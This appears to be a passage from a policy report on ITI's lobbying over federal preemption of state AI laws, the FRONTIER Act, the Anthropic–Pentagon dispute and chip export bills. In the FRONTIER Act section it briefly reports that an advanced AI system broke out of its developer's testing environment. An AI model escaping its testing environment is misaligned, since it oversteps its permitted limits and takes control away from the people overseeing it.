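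On December 10 Oxman urged Trump and Congress to create a "clear, preemptive national framework" so that businesses would not face "fifty different regulatory regimes", according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025). Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", the next day. The order was already widely expected, so the timing is weak evidence of ITI's influence.

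In the order, Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) describes the order's instructions to three agencies. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state ones. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI systems alter truthful answers.

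Trump also asked his advisers to draft recommendations for a federal law. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the framework Oxman wanted still depended on Congress. California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected to the order, according to *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025).

### The arguments for and against preemption

Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot reasonably follow 50 sets of AI rules. The US Chamber's coalition counted more than 1,000 state and local AI bills in the first months of 2025. It added that state rules also affect states that have none, because companies tend to build one national product that meets other states' requirements. A law in one large state could therefore affect what people elsewhere can buy.

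The Chamber says small businesses would suffer most because they have the least money for lawyers. It cites its own finding that 25 per cent of small business owners avoid AI tools because of legal or compliance worries. Aaron Cooper, BSA's senior vice president for global policy, told Hilu (2025), in *BSA SVP Global Policy Aaron Cooper Calls for Federal AI Framework*, that 50 different laws would also reduce the competitiveness of companies that use AI but don't build it. Supporters of a pause also say it would give Congress time to write national rules before China catches up.

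The evidence for these costs is weak. Most of the 1,000 bills never became law. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), which opposes preemption, says states adopted or enacted around 100 measures in 2025. The Chamber's survey figure covers legal worries of every kind, so it does not show how many owners would use AI if state laws were uniform.

Opponents say the moratorium would have removed protections without replacing them. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), more than 100 organisations, including ARI, pointed to sexualised chatbot conversations with children, biased health care decisions and deepfakes. They argued that a company could escape responsibility even if it deliberately designed a harmful algorithm. They also disputed that regulation slows adoption, saying people will use AI more if they have reason to trust it.

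Cruz's committee replied that states could still enforce consumer protection laws and general laws on privacy and child safety. The House version also exempted laws with criminal penalties. So the claim of total immunity went too far, at least for the later drafts. But the opponents also objected that regulators often need AI-specific disclosure rules to find out whether a system has broken a general law.

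Legislators from several states and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues) that supporters were offering a false choice. They said the alternative to state laws was almost no lasting federal AI law, rather than a coherent national one. They also doubted that regulation would decide the race with China, which already regulated AI more than the United States did. They called compliance costs trivial for trillion-dollar companies, which may be true but does not answer the Chamber's point about small businesses.

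They also argued that the moratorium probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. This is one of their weaker arguments because Congress can often override state laws when it regulates interstate commerce. The political objection had broader support. A group of 260 state lawmakers, split almost evenly between the parties, told the Senate that the moratorium would "cut short democratic discussion" of AI policy, and 17 Republican governors also opposed it.

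ITI's October proposal paired preemption with a federal standard, which partly addresses the charge of a false choice. The standard might or might not protect people as well as the state laws it replaced, depending on what Congress put in it.

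## 2026: a federal AI bill, chip export controls and Anthropic's departure

At the end of 2025, ITI was asking Congress for a national AI framework that would override state laws. In June 2026 two House members published a draft of one, and ITI praised it. But by late November, one of the two members was rewriting the resulting bill so that stronger state laws would survive. ITI also led an industry letter in September against three chip export bills, and Anthropic quit the association within a week.

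### The January letter on preemption

Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, a letter dated January 28, 2026 and signed by 43 organisations, asked Congress to override certain state AI laws for a limited period. Most signatories were conservative or free-market groups, such as Americans for Tax Reform and the Goldwater Institute. NetChoice and CCIA also signed, but ITI, TechNet, BSA, Chamber of Progress and the US Chamber did not.

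The signers wanted Congress to block state rules first and write national ones later, with existing laws and federal agency oversight still applying in the meantime. ITI had asked for preemption and a federal standard together, which may explain why it did not sign. The signers also praised Trump at some length, which may have put off associations that work with both parties.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

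Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their proposal on June 4 as a discussion draft, which is open to public comment before a bill is formally introduced. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

Its main duties would fall on "frontier" developers, which the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes as AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue. They would have to:

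- publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and decisions about releasing models;
- publish a safety report before releasing a new frontier model;
- report accidents to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which the bill would establish in law;
- undergo audits by independent organisations that CAISI licenses, twice a year according to Shaw.

Each violation could cost a company $1 million.

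In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. Shaw describes this as a bar on new state rules, but Trahan's office said the draft would also override an existing California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data. California's laws on chatbots and deepfake pornography would survive. State attorneys general could seek penalties from companies that broke the federal rules, although the federal government could take over by filing its own case. The draft was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium of 2025 and, unlike the moratorium, included federal duties.

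ITI praised the draft soon after its release. Oxman said ITI looked forward to working with Congress "to advance preemptive federal AI legislation". NetChoice called the draft "a great start" but objected to the audits and data-sharing requirements, which it said could put developers' trade secrets at risk. TechNet's chief executive, Linda Moore, said the draft should advance the debate about setting national rules and avoiding conflicting state ones, but she did not endorse the text.

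BSA (2026) called the draft "credible and substantive" and did not mention state laws. It liked the plans to strengthen CAISI and to restore legal protections for companies that share information about cyberattacks. It wanted a say in how the bill defined models, which companies it covered and what the audits involved. CCIA, Chamber of Progress and the US Chamber have no confirmed responses to the draft.

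None of the four associations that responded objected to preemption. Their reservations were about what companies would have to do in return, and ITI's known comments include no such reservations.

Opposition came from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". The heads of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, supported the audits but wanted states to keep leading on AI protections.

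### The staff trip to Austin

Days before the draft appeared, the ITI Institute flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. The group included senior counsels from the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide from Majority Whip Tom Emmer's office, and the legislative directors for two Democrats, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee. The aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies, Shaw reported for the news site Sludge.

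Shaw described the trip as part of a years-long industry campaign for a federal standard and pointed out that the draft came out four days after the aides returned. The aides appear in the headline as "Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill". It is not confirmed whether ITI replied to the article.

The timing does not show that the trip influenced the text. Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is 269 pages long and timestamped June 2, two days after the aides returned, so its drafters had probably written most of it before then. None of the aides described above worked in Obernolte's or Trahan's office. Lieu and Foushee also opposed the draft the day it was released. With Josh Gottheimer, another Democrat, they declined to support it, writing in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion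 Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

The trip is better evidence of access, because companies that wanted preemption spent three days with staff who would handle AI bills no matter who wrote them.

### From one national standard to a federal minimum

On July 23 the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, based on part of the June draft. It would set requirements that vary with a developer's size, including independent audits and incident reporting (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). An advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, said that kind of incident should not stay private.

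The bill covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers related to risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

On November 19 Trahan released a summary that changed this clause to "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast. Companies would have a common federal minimum but would still have to follow stricter state rules, which Oxman had asked Congress to prevent. ITI's position on the change is unconfirmed.

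The bill has little time left. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority.

CCIA has meanwhile kept fighting state bills itself. In May it asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. In October it posted *SIIA Led Coalition Letter on NYC Council AI Hearing*, a letter led by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) about AI legislation in New York City. It is unconfirmed whether ITI signed the letter.

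### Support for Anthropic against the Pentagon

ITI and its allies worked together most closely in 2026 on a dispute over government purchasing. Anthropic had pushed for limits on the military's use of its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, then declared the company a "supply-chain risk".

ITI wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on March 4. ITI objected to using the designation "in response to a procurement dispute" but did not name Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned' about declaring Anthropic* (2026). It said the resulting uncertainty could threaten the military's access to the best products.

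At about the same time, TechNet, CCIA, SIIA and BSA sent a separate letter asking the administration to use established purchasing procedures instead. They addressed it to Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026).

Anthropic challenged the designation in two federal courts. ITI, TechNet, CCIA and SIIA supported Anthropic in both with amicus briefs, which are arguments from groups not party to a case. Chamber of Progress signed a different brief with civil liberties groups and the libertarian Cato Institute.

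| Date in 2026 | Action | Signers among the seven |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Letter to Hegseth | ITI |
| Early March | Letter to Trump | TechNet, CCIA, BSA |
| March 16 | Brief to the appeals court in Washington | ITI, TechNet, CCIA |
| Mid-March | Brief to the district court in San Francisco | ITI, TechNet, CCIA |
| April 22 | Second brief to the appeals court | ITI, TechNet, CCIA |
| June | Second brief to the district court | ITI, TechNet, CCIA |
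| June | Separate brief to the district court | Chamber of Progress |

The filings and the groups' announcements show who signed. CCIA (2026) covers March 16, TechNet covers the first San Francisco brief, TechNet (2026) covers April, and CCIA's *Brief of Amici Curiae Industry Trade Associations* (2026) and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) cover June.

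The four associations focused mainly on procurement. In April they told the appeals court that they could speak for technology companies, including government contractors, about the risks the designation posed to federal purchasing. Many of ITI's members sell to the government and could face the same treatment in a contract dispute, so a company could support the briefs without sharing Anthropic's views on surveillance or weapons.

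### Three bills on chips

The administration had loosened some export controls in Trump's second term, allowing Nvidia and AMD to sell certain chips in China. Members of both parties responded with bills that would close gaps in the existing controls or limit the administration's freedom to loosen them.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving exports of sensitive chips to adversary nations, and to allow time for a review. It would also write Trump's current limits on the most advanced chips into law. The bill would bar sales of other advanced chips if they benefit adversaries' militaries or harm American supply, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. The supply condition resembles the GAIN AI Act, which ITI opposed in 2025.

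The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, and exporters to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. In 2025, ITI asked Congress to study the technology first. A version proposed as a House amendment in June partly met that request, as it provided for consultation with security and privacy experts and a report to Congress within 210 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

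Under the MATCH Act, the Commerce and State departments would press allied countries to adopt U.S.-style controls on chipmaking machines. If an ally refused, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's equipment makers. The committee text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) includes a presumption against licences to supply key chip factories and requires a licence to service their equipment. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which makes lithography machines used in chip production.

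The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March. It also advanced the MATCH Act. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), by mid-July Senate leaders planned to include all three in the manager's amendment to the NDAA, a package of changes that committee leaders offer together. The NDAA passes every year, so adding a bill to it is often the bill's best chance of becoming law.

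### ITI's letter and the case for the bills

On September 3, ITI and other industry groups sent a letter asking the House and Senate Armed Services committees to drop the three bills from the NDAA. The full list of signers is unconfirmed, and it is unclear whether any of ITI's six usual allies signed. ITI said the letter showed "widespread support" across the technology and broader business sectors.

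The groups argued that the bills would weaken America's position in world markets. They said chip tracking would make foreign customers less willing to trust American products, even if it only gave the impression of more government control, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). They also thought the MATCH Act would damage diplomacy. Curi reported that ITI still called the AI OVERWATCH Act's review period "an eternity" after it was cut from two years to 18 months. A chip can lose much of its commercial value in that time as newer ones come out.

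Supporters include national security groups, leading Senate Democrats and conservative organisations. FDD Action (2026) warned in a coalition letter of June 17 that China was catching up through smuggling, remote access to chips in the cloud and weak controls in allied countries. American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation wrote to House Republican leaders on August 27. They argued in the foundation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* that advanced computing power was critical to intelligence, cyber warfare and weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, ITI's partner in the 2024 campaign for the AI Safety Institute, also welcomed the bills in Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*.

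Nvidia's sales figures complicate both arguments. In the second quarter of 2026, less than 1 per cent of its data centre revenue came from selling the H200, an older chip that the administration had licensed for export, in China. Blocking those sales would have cost Nvidia little at the time. The commercial harm ITI predicts would have to come from lost future sales or from customers elsewhere switching to other suppliers, and ITI has not publicly estimated either.

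The low figure also means that licensed H200 sales were not yet a large source of computing power for China. Smuggling may matter more, since more advanced Nvidia chips have reached China through third countries despite the controls. The administration has tried to stop this, and the Chip Security Act addresses it directly, so the case for the act does not depend on how many chips Nvidia sells legally. The Dutch objection to the MATCH Act supports ITI's warning about diplomacy, but it also suggests that persuasion alone may not bring allies' controls into line.

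The White House's position was less clear than the committee votes. Curi reported that the White House had given technical assistance before the bills went into the Senate package, while Semafor reported that it opposed them. Both reports can be true, because technical assistance is help with drafting and doesn't commit an administration to supporting a bill.

### Anthropic leaves ITI

Curi reported on September 8 that Anthropic was leaving ITI. Anthropic supported all three bills and ended its membership over ITI's efforts to stop them. ITI also attributed Anthropic's decision to "the broad consensus position of the ITI membership" that the bills should not advance in the NDAA.

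The two sides therefore agree on why Anthropic left. ITI's claim that its membership "is aligned" against the bills is harder to accept for the period before Anthropic left, since Anthropic was still a member when the letter went out. Whether the other members voted, and how, is unconfirmed.

Anthropic's position also suits its business, because tighter controls would hold back competing Chinese model developers and Anthropic doesn't sell chips. But commercial interest is not a full explanation, since OpenAI also competes with Chinese developers and was still a member of ITI after the letter. Anthropic had already differed from OpenAI and Google over state AI safety legislation, and in July it was the only major company that did not directly sign a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

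Anthropic left ITI only three months after the group filed its last brief supporting the company in the Pentagon case. In those briefs, ITI could defend Anthropic while protecting other members' interests as government suppliers. But members' interests conflicted over the chip bills, because Nvidia and AMD, both ITI members, stood to lose sales from controls that Anthropic wanted.

### The chip bills at the end of 2026

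The US Chamber of Commerce's position on the three bills is also unconfirmed. In its October *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the Chamber supported measures on cybersecurity and data centres in orbit, and opposed limits on share buybacks by defence contractors. It also endorsed a measure on organised retail crime from the Senate manager's amendment, which contained the chip bills, but that endorsement did not extend to them.

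By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the NDAA, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Roll Call had reported in September that the bill would not move until after the November elections. The chip bills' opponents were still campaigning on November 17. In a column that day, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress not to harm the chip industry.

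The final text was unconfirmed in early December. A provision in the Senate package can still be dropped, as the GAIN AI Act was in 2025.
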